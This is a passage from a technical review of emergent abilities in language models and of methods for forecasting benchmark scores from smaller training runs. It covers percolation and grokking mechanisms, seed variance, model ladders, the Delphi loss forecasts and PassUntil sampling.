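An ability that needs a hundred skills takes only about seven times as long to appear as one that needs a single skill, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of skills. The table also shows why the rise looks sharper for complex abilities. Going from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance takes about 22 times as much training with one skill, but less than twice as much with a hundred. Scaling charts usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which the rise for a hundred skills would look almost vertical.

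A forecaster could use this mechanism by testing each component skill separately, extrapolating each score and multiplying the results. If a task needs three skills and a model has success rates of 90, 90 and 10 per cent, its overall rate is about 8 per cent, and almost all the uncertainty is about when the third skill will improve. The method fails if the forecaster omits a component. All the components were known in the experiments with coloured shapes, but no one has a complete list for a task such as breaking into a computer network. Okawa and colleagues also tested photographs of celebrities, with hair colour, smiling and gender as the attributes, and even there the predicted order held only partly. The model learned one unseen combination before some of those in its training set, which they attribute to an excess of women in the photographs.

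The amount of data mattered too. The diffusion model learned to change colour after the researchers had added about ten images of one relevant combination, but the threshold for learning to change shape was higher. The formula doesn't predict either threshold.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) take the scaling law for loss as given and add a statistical account of how text draws on basic skills, without modelling the training process. They derive that competence at combinations of skills emerges at nearly the same scale as competence at the skills themselves. A forecaster could therefore use the scale at which basic skills emerge to estimate when their combinations will, but would still have to predict the basic skills separately. The result also suggests that a model's abilities would be hard to list in advance. A model with 1,000 basic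 skills has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and if the theory is right, many of these could become available at around the same time.

### When scattered facts join up

A model may also improve abruptly because separate facts become connected. Someone who has read that men walk and are stoic, and that lawyers are stoic, can guess that lawyers walk, even without reading it. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, treat this kind of guess as a network problem. A thing and a property are linked if a training sentence mentions them together. The links first form many small clusters. As links accumulate, the clusters merge, and at a certain density one cluster quickly grows to include a large share of all the things and properties, a change physicists call percolation. A model that can follow chains of links could then judge pairs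 it had never seen.

For randomly placed links between E things and K properties, the change occurs when the fraction of possible links that are present reaches about

$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{E\,K}}$$

With 90 things and 1,800 properties, there are 162,000 possible pairs, and the threshold is about 402 of them, or about 0.25%.

To test this, Lubana and colleagues wrote an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words can go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on fresh sentences from this language and gave it tasks such as unscrambling sentences. After about 100 training steps, the network was producing grammatical sentences. At about 1,000 steps, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together, and shortly afterwards it became better at unscrambling.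 Much later, it began to match things with suitable descriptions, reaching an accuracy of 30 to 35 per cent. Memorising the pairs it had seen could have given it at most 20 per cent, so it was also inferring pairs it had not seen.

The theory predicts that the number of training steps before this last change grows with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties would double it. When the team varied the number of properties, this held for matching descriptions. But for unscrambling sentences that contained descriptions, the number of steps grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times as many steps. When the team doubled the number of things, the exponent rose to nearly 2. The team has no explanation for either exponent.

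Of these mechanisms, this one comes closest to forecasting a threshold. But the formula only predicts how the threshold moves when the data changes, so someone must first observe the threshold in at least one run. The formula also worked for the underlying structure but failed for the task that depended on that structure, even though the researchers knew every rule of the language. The order of events may be more useful than the formula, because if several abilities depend on one structure, a test for that structure could give warning of all of them. For this reason, Lubana and colleagues would reserve the word "emergent" for cases where several tasks improve together as the model learns something they share.

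### Changes inside the network before the jump

Some networks memorise their training examples and then, long afterwards, abruptly begin to get unseen examples right, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening inside one such network. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of these right while still failing on the others. Then, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

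The finished network adds two numbers by turning each into an angle on a circle, combining the angles, and giving the number whose angle matches the total. It does this at five frequencies at once, like five clock hands turning at different speeds, and only the right answer matches at all five. The network did much worse when the researchers removed any of these frequencies, and slightly better when they removed everything else from its output.

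This let them track the method's development during training in two ways. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and measured how well it did. For the *excluded loss*, they removed those five and measured how well it did on the training sums. They call such quantities progress measures because these change gradually before the visible jump.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums |
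|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorises the training sums | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Builds the rotation method | Low and flat | High and flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Loses the memorised answers | Low | Drops suddenly |

So the rotation method was largely in place before the test scores showed any sign of it. The networks seem to have slowly replaced one solution with the other because of weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. The rotation method gets the same training sums right with smaller parameters, so weight decay pushes the networks towards it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks didn't grok.

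The loss on unseen sums is a continuous measure, but like accuracy, it stayed flat until the jump. A developer who had followed the advice to replace exact match with a smoother score would therefore still have had no warning without examining the inside of the network.

It was available only in retrospect, because Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to learn which five frequencies to track. They say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, reports that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. Such a measure might still help with the next model once an ability has appeared in one, but there is no finished mechanism to study for an ability that no model has.

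Later theory has done better at prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Varma and colleagues that explains grokking as competition between a memorising solution and a general one, in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. A general solution is equally efficient however many examples it covers, while memorising becomes less efficient with each added example, so the general solution should become the more efficient one above some amount of training data. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough dataset, and that a network trained on close to the threshold amount of data would reach only middling test accuracy. Their experiments confirmed both effects. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) cites other work on the same idea of a critical dataset size.

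It is doubtful how far these findings apply to the pretraining of large language models. Grokking occurs when a network sees the same examples repeatedly. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared. Lubana and colleagues point out that researchers generally study emergence where a model is unlikely to see the same example many times. An explanation that begins with perfect memorisation of the training set is unlikely to account for jumps in that setting.

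### Luck between identical runs

Two training runs with the same recipe and model size can turn out differently because a number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. Scaling charts usually show a single run at each size, so readers can't tell from them how much of a jump is due to luck.

For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a team mostly at Harvard trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. With very few layers, every network failed the longer sums. At three layers, some did very well while others still failed, and few scored in between, so a histogram of the scores had two peaks. As the networks got larger, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, and the successful runs became more accurate. The most common score,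 however, jumped from the low peak to the high one at a single size. Someone who had trained only one network at each size would probably have seen a similar jump.

As a simplified example of the effect, suppose the chance of success is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four successive model sizes, and a developer trains one model at each size.

| Result of the four runs, smallest to largest | Chance of seeing it |
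|---|---|
| Fail, succeed, succeed, succeed | 15 per cent |
| Fail, fail, succeed, succeed | 34 per cent |
| Fail, fail, fail, succeed | 23 per cent |
| A success followed by a failure at a larger size | 25 per cent |
| All fail or all succeed | 4 per cent |

All the developers would be sampling from the same gradual trend, but most would report a clean jump. They would disagree about where it occurred, and a quarter of the developers would find that the ability appeared and then disappeared.

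The two peaks also appeared when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so all-or-nothing marking did not cause them. The same approach can explain some scores that fall before they rise. On a counting task with 250 seeds at each size, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded.

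Pretraining a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so the team used a substitute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of the last layers with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored at about the level of guessing or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with the 10 per cent mixture.

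These results need a cautious reading because the copies all shared the same pretraining, so they were far from independent, and the groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. A third experiment, in which small networks were trained from scratch on artificial English sentences, is better evidence that seeds can determine what a model learns. The training sentences were consistent with two rules for turning a statement into a question. Most six-layer networks learned the correct rule and scored 100 per cent on new sentences, but some learned the wrong one and scored zero.

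If large models behave in this way, a forecast of an ability near its threshold should give the chance of success and the scores to expect from success and failure. Suppose that a planned model has a 60 per cent chance of success, and that successful runs score 90 per cent and failed ones 5 per cent. The average, 56 per cent, is a poor forecast because no run will score close to it. The developer could not tell from the loss whether a run had succeeded. Across 80 seeds, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, even where the distribution of MMLU scores had two.

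Repeated training runs of small models could at least show that an ability is possible. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 runs have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The team found that the first successes came at sizes well below the visible jump, which suggests that a developer could get early warning by training some extra small models. The developer would still have to extrapolate the chance of success to the large model, which it would probably train only once.

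### From small networks to frontier models

Small experiments can show that a mechanism is sufficient to cause a jump, and they can refute sweeping claims, such as that better scoring would smooth out every jump. They can't show which mechanism, if any, produced a particular jump in GPT-3 or PaLM, because rare skills, missing components, unconnected facts and bad luck would all give much the same chart, with a flat stretch followed by a rise. Okawa and colleagues compare their diffusion model to a laboratory mouse, which can suggest hypotheses about human medicine but isn't enough to decide how to treat a patient.

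The mechanisms lead to different predictions that researchers could test on models of moderate size. If rarity sets the threshold, adding more examples of a skill to the training text should make the skill appear earlier by a calculable amount. If a missing component is responsible, testing the component skills separately should show one lagging behind the others. If luck is responsible, repeating the run with new random seeds should sometimes remove the jump. Researchers can also look inside the network, but this is laborious. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one method in a single-layer network, and larger models use many more circuits on much harder problems. Berti and colleagues say that researchers have begun to find internal mechanisms for a handful of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued, and that most of the rest remain untested.

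In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) study what happens as a model's data, size and training steps all increase without limit. They treat the emergent abilities of real models as approximations to the model's behaviour in this limit, so emergence in their sense requires that the limit exist. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, and if the blocks kept magnifying small differences between inputs, the model's output would never converge as more blocks were added. They prove that the limit exists exactly when, beyond some depth, no block magnifies differences and the blocks converge quickly enough to a common form.

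By this criterion, designs like GPT-2 show emergence, but designs like the earlier GPT-1 do not. Shu and colleagues report experiments on open models in support of the theory, and they also derive how quickly loss should fall with data, size and training steps. A developer might use the criterion to reject an unstable design before paying for a large training run. But the criterion applies to an architecture as a whole, so a developer whose design passes would still not know how large the model must be before it can add numbers.

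## Forecasting test scores from smaller training runs

A developer can forecast how a planned model will perform without a theory of why abilities appear. It trains a series of smaller models of increasing size, called a model ladder, tests each one, fits a curve to the results and extends the curve to the planned model. This works well for pretraining loss. In 2026 one team published a loss forecast in advance that proved accurate to within 0.2 per cent. Forecasts of scores on particular tests have been much less reliable.

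### Direct and two-step forecasts

The direct method fits a curve from training compute straight to the test score. One common formula is

$$-\log(\text{score}) = \frac{a}{C^{b}}$$

where C is training compute and a and b are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the score approaches 100 per cent without passing it. Another common choice is an S-shaped curve:

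$$\text{score} = \sigma(u + v\log_{10} C), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here u and v are fitted constants, and σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. It gives 0.12 for −2, 0.5 for 0 and 0.88 for 2. Each tenfold increase in compute adds v to the number inside the brackets.

The two-step method goes through an intermediate quantity, usually the model's loss on the right answers to the test questions. This loss often improves while the score is still in the noise floor. The first step predicts the loss from compute, and the second predicts the score from the loss:

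$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma\big(k\,(m - \text{loss})\big)$$

As before, E is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. The constant m is the loss at which the score reaches 50 per cent, and k sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

Suppose a developer has trained three models, measured their losses and scores on a mathematics test, and wants forecasts for models trained with 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest. The numbers in this example are invented.

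| Compute | Loss on right answers | Measured score | Two-step forecast | Direct forecast, first formula | Direct forecast, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.20 | 2.7% | | | |
| 10²¹ | 1.00 | 11.9% | | | |
| 10²² | 0.85 | 31.0% | | | |
| 10²³ | 0.74 (forecast) | | 52% | 51% | 66% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.65 (forecast) | | 68% | 68% | 89% |

In the first step, the developer sees that the loss fell by 0.20 and then by 0.15, which is three-quarters as much. If each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by three-quarters as much as the previous one, the next two falls will be 0.11 and 0.08. This pattern corresponds to E = 0.4, A = 253 and α = 0.125 in the formula.

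For the second step, the developer applies the inverse of σ to the three measured scores and gets −3.6, −2.0 and −0.8. These values rise by 8 for each unit the loss falls, so k = 8, and they would reach zero at a loss of 0.75, so m = 0.75. A loss of 0.7375 at 10²³ FLOP then gives a forecast score of σ(0.1), or 52 per cent.

Both direct curves pass within 1.5 percentage points of every measured score, but at 10²⁴ FLOP they differ by about 20 points. The developer can't tell from the three measurements which curve to trust. The two-step forecast happens to agree with the first direct curve here, but with other numbers it might not.

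The second step can also magnify errors from the first. An error of 0.02 in the forecast loss would change the forecast score by about 4 points at 10²³ FLOP, where the curve is steep, but by less than half a point at 10²⁰ FLOP, where it is nearly flat. Forecasters therefore need the most accurate loss forecasts for models whose scores are about to rise quickly.

### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

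OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known early example of a direct forecast. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises. The forecast used the first direct formula above, with −log(score) averaged over the problems, and was close to the actual result.

This average becomes infinite if a model never solves one of the problems, so OpenAI could use only problems that even its small models solved occasionally. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164. The forecast therefore gave no information about problems the small models could not solve at all, which matter most for emergence.

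OpenAI said it recorded the forecast before training finished, but it published the forecast only with the result, so outsiders can't verify the order. The same report describes a task on which simple extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, one of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

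Meta used the two-step method to forecast the largest Llama 3 (2024) model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice school science questions. The forecast was slightly too low. For the second step, Meta combined its small models with older Llama 2 models, which together covered more of the curve from loss to score. Meta published this forecast, too, alongside the finished model.

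The accuracy of the two-step method varies between tasks. In one held-out test, researchers fitted both steps to a ladder of models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then forecast the scores of existing models with 7 billion and 13 billion. Their MMLU forecasts were within about 1 per cent of the true scores. On four other tasks, where scores tended to fluctuate more, the average error was 6.9 percentage points. Using less compute for the ladder tended to make the forecasts worse.

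Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hinted Scaling Laws* that a common way to avoid the noise floor is to fit only models that already score above chance. Forecasts made this way can estimate how strong an ability will become once it is detectable, but not when it will first appear.

### Delphi's forecast of its own loss

The best evidence that developers can forecast loss comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models. In May 2026 it released Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP of compute. Marin fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and pre-registered a forecast of the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss and required 300 times less compute than the run itself.

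The accuracy of the forecasts depended heavily on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs, three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The Delphi team's forecasts missed the final loss by an average of 0.018. The standard formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted to 81 smaller Delphi runs, missed by 0.149. Since loss is a logarithm, these errors correspond to misjudging the typical probability the model assigns to the right token by about 2 and 16 per cent.

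A third method, which used a neural network designed for tables of data to predict where the standard formula would go wrong, had a still lower average error of 0.009. At 10²³ FLOP, however, its error was 0.032, about five times its error at 10²² FLOP. The large runs had already finished when the researchers tried the standard formula and the neural network on them, so these comparisons are held-out tests.

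Marin has since published another forecast before launching a run at 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252. The model has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. It finished with a lower loss than forecast, which is good for its users but is still an error in the scaling law's prediction, and matters as much as an equally large error in the other direction.

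Two successes at 10²³ FLOP don't guarantee success at larger scales or with other recipes. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits could imply very different compute requirements on four ladders, including Delphi. Still, Marin risked being publicly wrong, and its first forecast was very accurate.

### Delphi's test scores

Marin also uses Delphi to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K by the two-step method. For the first step, it measures the probability that each model assigns to the right option or the right written answer. These probabilities improve smoothly even in the small models. The scores themselves stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, so the ladder provides almost no data for the second step, and Marin fits the curve from probability to score using models from outside the ladder. When describing the released models, Marin calls the loss forecast pre-registered,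 but not the benchmark forecasts.

Van Adrichem and colleagues rebuilt the GSM8K forecast as a held-out test. They used one model at each of the ten compute budgets in Marin's original ladder. Their intermediate quantity was bits per byte, a model's loss on the worked solutions in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Their measurements differed from Marin's by less than 1 per cent on average, so the reconstruction was probably faithful.

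Fitting both steps to the smaller Delphi models alone gave a forecast close to zero for the 10²³ FLOP model, an error of 16 to 24 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the second step fitted an S-curve to scores that were all near zero.

The researchers then added the eleven outside models that Marin had used. The second step now fitted well because these models had much higher scores. But when the researchers left out several of the larger Delphi models, the first step misjudged the bits per byte. The 10²³ FLOP model had only just risen above the noise floor and was close to the steepest part of the curve, so small errors in bits per byte produced large errors in the score, as in the invented example above.

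The direct method had smaller errors, but its forecasts were still poor. The largest model got 25.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems right. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an S-curve to results from models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and the curve's forecast was 13 percentage points too low. Including models trained with up to 10²² FLOP, a hundred times as much compute, reduced the error by only one point, because every model below 10²² FLOP had scored between 0.5 and 2 per cent.

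A forecast fitted to scores near zero can also be far too high. The researchers fitted an S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted a score close to 100 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12 per cent. The small models' scores gave almost no information about where the curve would begin to rise or how steeply. Giving the models hints made the forecasts much more accurate, but it also changed the small models' task.

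Borrowing models from outside the ladder is of limited use at the frontier. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that it requires existing models stronger than the planned one. A developer about to train the world's most capable model has none to borrow. The method also assumes that outside models follow the same curve from loss to score as the models in the ladder, even though they were trained on different text.

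Post-training also makes forecasting harder. When the same team tried the first step on four families of released models that had been through post-training, the formula fit their losses much less closely than it fit Delphi's. In three of the families, the fitted value of E was zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict every word of a solution with certainty. More likely, the researchers had too few models in each family to estimate E.

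The evidence on Delphi's scores comes from one mathematics test, GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not repeat the reconstruction for MMLU or HumanEval, so Marin's forecasts for those tests may have been more or less accurate. But the GSM8K result shows that forecasting general loss accurately doesn't ensure an accurate forecast of a particular score, even within one carefully built ladder.

### Tasks that follow no steady trend

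Some forecasters predict an average over several tasks because single tasks are harder to predict. Gadre and colleagues, for instance, related a model's loss to its average error over a group of tasks. If forecasts for 16 tasks are typically off by about 8 points each, and these errors are independent, the forecast average will be off by only about 2 points. A forecaster can therefore predict the average accurately and still not know which tasks the model will be good at.

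Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and looked at each one separately. They asked whether its scores followed a simple relationship with pretraining loss:

$$\text{score} = a\,e^{\,c\,\times\,\text{loss}} + b$$

If this holds, plotting the scores against the transformed loss gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, behaved this way. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

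Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by shape and did not use the small models to predict the large ones, so the 39 per cent is not a success rate for forecasts. A method that allows for the bend may still predict a curve that stays flat and then rises. A line that is straight over the tested range may also bend beyond it, as GPT-4's reversal on Hindsight Neglect shows. The percentage also depends on which tasks and models Gadre and colleagues chose, although many of the tasks were popular.

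The choice of validation text, the held-back text on which researchers measure loss, can reverse a comparison between models trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. One task was CoQA, in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. The RedPajama models did better on CoQA than C4 models with the same loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

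A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code, while C4 is mostly ordinary web text. A model trained on C4 must be stronger overall to match a RedPajama model's loss on code, so it does better on other tasks. The same loss can therefore correspond to different task performance, depending on the training data. A two-step forecast is more reliable when the small models and the planned model are trained on the same text and the developer measures their loss on the same validation text.

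Small differences in how researchers run a test can also affect the trend in scores. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that appeared both in the earlier data and in another large collection of models. Three of them showed different trends in the two collections. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one collection and followed a clean trend in the other, where the questions had more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one collection showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal it.

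### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a further difficulty, because a model usually gets the point only if it assigns the right option a higher probability than any wrong option. The invented figures below show how this can hide steady progress on one question.

| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of best wrong option | Loss on right option | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
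| Small | 2% | 1% | 3.9 | 1 |
| Medium | 4% | 5% | 3.2 | 0 |
| Large | 8% | 6% | 2.5 | 1 |

The right option's probability doubles with each model, so its loss falls smoothly and a forecaster could easily extend the trend. But the answer changes from right to wrong and back, because the most likely wrong option becomes more likely than the right one and then less likely.

This is probably common. A model that has learned that the answer to a question is a French city will give more probability to Lyon and Marseille as well as to Paris. Wei and colleagues' LaMDA results fit this pattern.

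A forecaster could try to extrapolate the probabilities of the wrong options too. This has to be done question by question, because averages don't show which option is most probable on each question. Suppose a test has two questions, and on both the model gives the right option a probability of 6 per cent and the most probable wrong option 4 per cent. The model gets both right. If the wrong option instead has 1 per cent on one question and 7 per cent on the other, the averages are unchanged but the model gets only one right.

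GSM8K and HumanEval have no fixed list of wrong answers, so the difficulty does not arise in the same form. The problem on these tests is usually that a long answer must be right in every part, as in the earlier ten-token example.

### Tuning the small models

Poorly trained small models can also make a forecast wrong. Before each run, a developer chooses settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. A bad choice leaves the model with a higher loss than it could have reached. If that happens more often at some sizes than at others, the fitted curve will have the wrong slope.

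Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that this is the main reason scaling laws have seemed unreliable in very small models. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many randomly chosen settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and tested it on a held-out 268-million-parameter model. With 4 settings at each scale, no law was visible. With 16 it had not fully appeared, and with 64 it was clear but imprecise. The fitted law predicted the larger model's loss accurately only with 256 settings.

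Other improvements mattered less. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the forecast by 98 per cent, but a rough law was visible without it. The choice of which parameters to count towards a model's size made little difference, though researchers have long argued about it.

Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Random settings brought the loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible 7.9 per cent of the time at 4 million parameters and 28.1 per cent of the time at 134 million. A developer who tries four random settings has a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one in that range for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger. The smallest models will therefore tend to perform worse than they could, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

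Thorough tuning is practical at this scale. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 settings at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters would take about a third of that compute.

This only partly answers the doubts about small experiments, because it applies to loss. Lourie and colleagues do not claim that tuning makes scores on individual tasks predictable. Tuning also doesn't make long extrapolations reliable. When they fitted separate scaling laws to different samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out. The estimates of E varied wildly because small models are far from the scale at which loss approaches E.

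The first step of the invented forecast shows how this happens. Suppose the middle model's loss had been 1.01 instead of 1.00, a difference that slightly worse settings could easily cause. The two drops in loss would be 0.19 and 0.16, and the estimate of E would fall from 0.40 to about zero. The forecast loss would be lower by 0.02 at 10²³ FLOP and by 0.05 at 10²⁴. With the second step unchanged, the forecast score at 10²⁴ would rise from 68 to 77 per cent.

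Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the layers that keep the network's internal values within a steady range. One version improved faster over the sizes they tested. If each version was allowed its own E, the extrapolated curves crossed and the other version did better at larger sizes. If both were assumed to have the same E, the first version stayed ahead. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they relied mainly on the comparison near the sizes they had tested.

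A forecaster can at least report this uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei have developed an algorithm that searches a chosen range of constants and gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the loss predicted by every near-optimal fit. The usual statistical error bars are a poor substitute because they assume that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a normal distribution, and extrapolation tends to violate both assumptions. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, reports a simulation in which these error bars were too narrow beyond the range of the fitted data.

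How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same text have much the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. A researcher who only wants to improve a model's design can therefore compare losses and ignore test scores. Comparing losses isn't enough for someone who has to judge whether a planned model will be able to write working attack software.

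## Forecasting an ability that no smaller model yet shows

A model ladder is least informative when every model on it scores close to zero, which is also when a new ability would be most surprising. Researchers have tried to get more information from the small models by letting them attempt each question thousands of times, training them on the task, giving them hints, or having them take over a task that a stronger model has almost finished.

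### Why scores near zero fit so many curves

Suppose four models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP all score zero on a test. A curve that starts to rise at 10²³ FLOP fits these scores perfectly, as do one that starts to rise at 10²⁶ and one that never rises.

Scores slightly above zero are not much more useful for forecasting than scores of zero. The S-curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model would score nearly 100 per cent on AIME, but it scored 12 per cent. That prediction probably depended on a handful of correct answers from the two smallest models. Van Adrichem and colleagues had given each model ten attempts at each of 60 problems, or 600 attempts per model. In a separate measurement with 4,096 attempts per problem, the two smallest models succeeded about 0.18 and 0.67 per cent of the time. At those rates, the smaller model would get about one of its 600 answers right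 and the larger about four.

Chance could easily have turned those four successes into two or six. If the smaller model gets one answer right, an S-curve drawn exactly through the two scores gives these forecasts:

| Correct answers by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, out of 600 | Forecast for the 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 6 | 60% |

The smaller model also had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting nothing right. In that case, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, and the forecast for the large model approaches 100 per cent. The forecaster then needs another measurement that distinguishes the small models from one another.

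### Sampling until the model succeeds

The most direct remedy is to keep sampling answers until the model succeeds. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a program checks each answer. Sampling stops after r successes, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With r = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 8,000th attempt gets an estimate of 0.0125 per cent, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly have given it zero.

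Rarer abilities take more attempts to measure. If the true success rate is p, reaching r successes takes r/p attempts on average, so two successes take about 20 attempts if p is one in ten and 200,000 if it is one in 100,000. Hu and colleagues stopped at about 100,000 attempts per question. Estimates from so few successes are also rough. With r = 1 and a true rate of one in 10,000, the average estimate is about nine times the true rate, because an occasional early success makes 1/K very large. With r = 2, it is about twice the true rate.

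For the forecast itself, they used

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = \frac{c}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. This is OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 with parameters in place of compute. They fitted it to each question separately, since easy questions approach 100 per cent while hard ones have barely moved. Where the small models had too few successes on a question, they estimated its success rate from the loss on the right answer.

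They trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on code mixed with general text, and used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Training text | Forecast | Measured | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
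| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | Mixed | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The abstract gives the first of these errors, but the other three suggest that its small size was partly luck. Even the worst forecast is still impressive for a success rate of about one in 400. The main weakness is the short extrapolation, since the target model took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. Hu and colleagues say they made the HumanEval forecast before training started, but they published it with the result.

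Hu and colleagues had less success with eight BIG-bench tasks that ask a model to work out an unusual pattern from four examples. On three, their smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so those models' success rates were too low to measure. On the other five, scores improved faster and faster compared with the formula. They fitted curves to these results afterwards but did not forecast them.

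One explanation is that a network may contain two methods for the same task, and the better one determines the score. In an invented example, the first method's −log(success rate) starts at 8 and falls by a fifth each time the model doubles in size, while the second method's starts at 40 and halves each time. The first method is better in the first four models, whose success rates rise from 0.03 to 1.7 per cent. Extending that trend gives forecasts of 3.8 and 7.3 per cent for the next two models, but they score 8 and 29 per cent because the second method is now better.

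Hu and colleagues call their test of this explanation superficial, because it showed only that a curve assuming two methods fits better than a curve assuming one, and the extra constants would help it fit better even if the explanation were wrong. They also proved that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the formula, would make progress slow down relative to the formula, so multi-step reasoning can't account for the acceleration.

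PassUntil also needs a test on which guessing scores zero. On a four-option question, random guessing succeeds after about four attempts, which hides any slight knowledge a model has. This requirement rules out MMLU and most of the other tests on which researchers first reported emergence.

### Fine-tuning the small models

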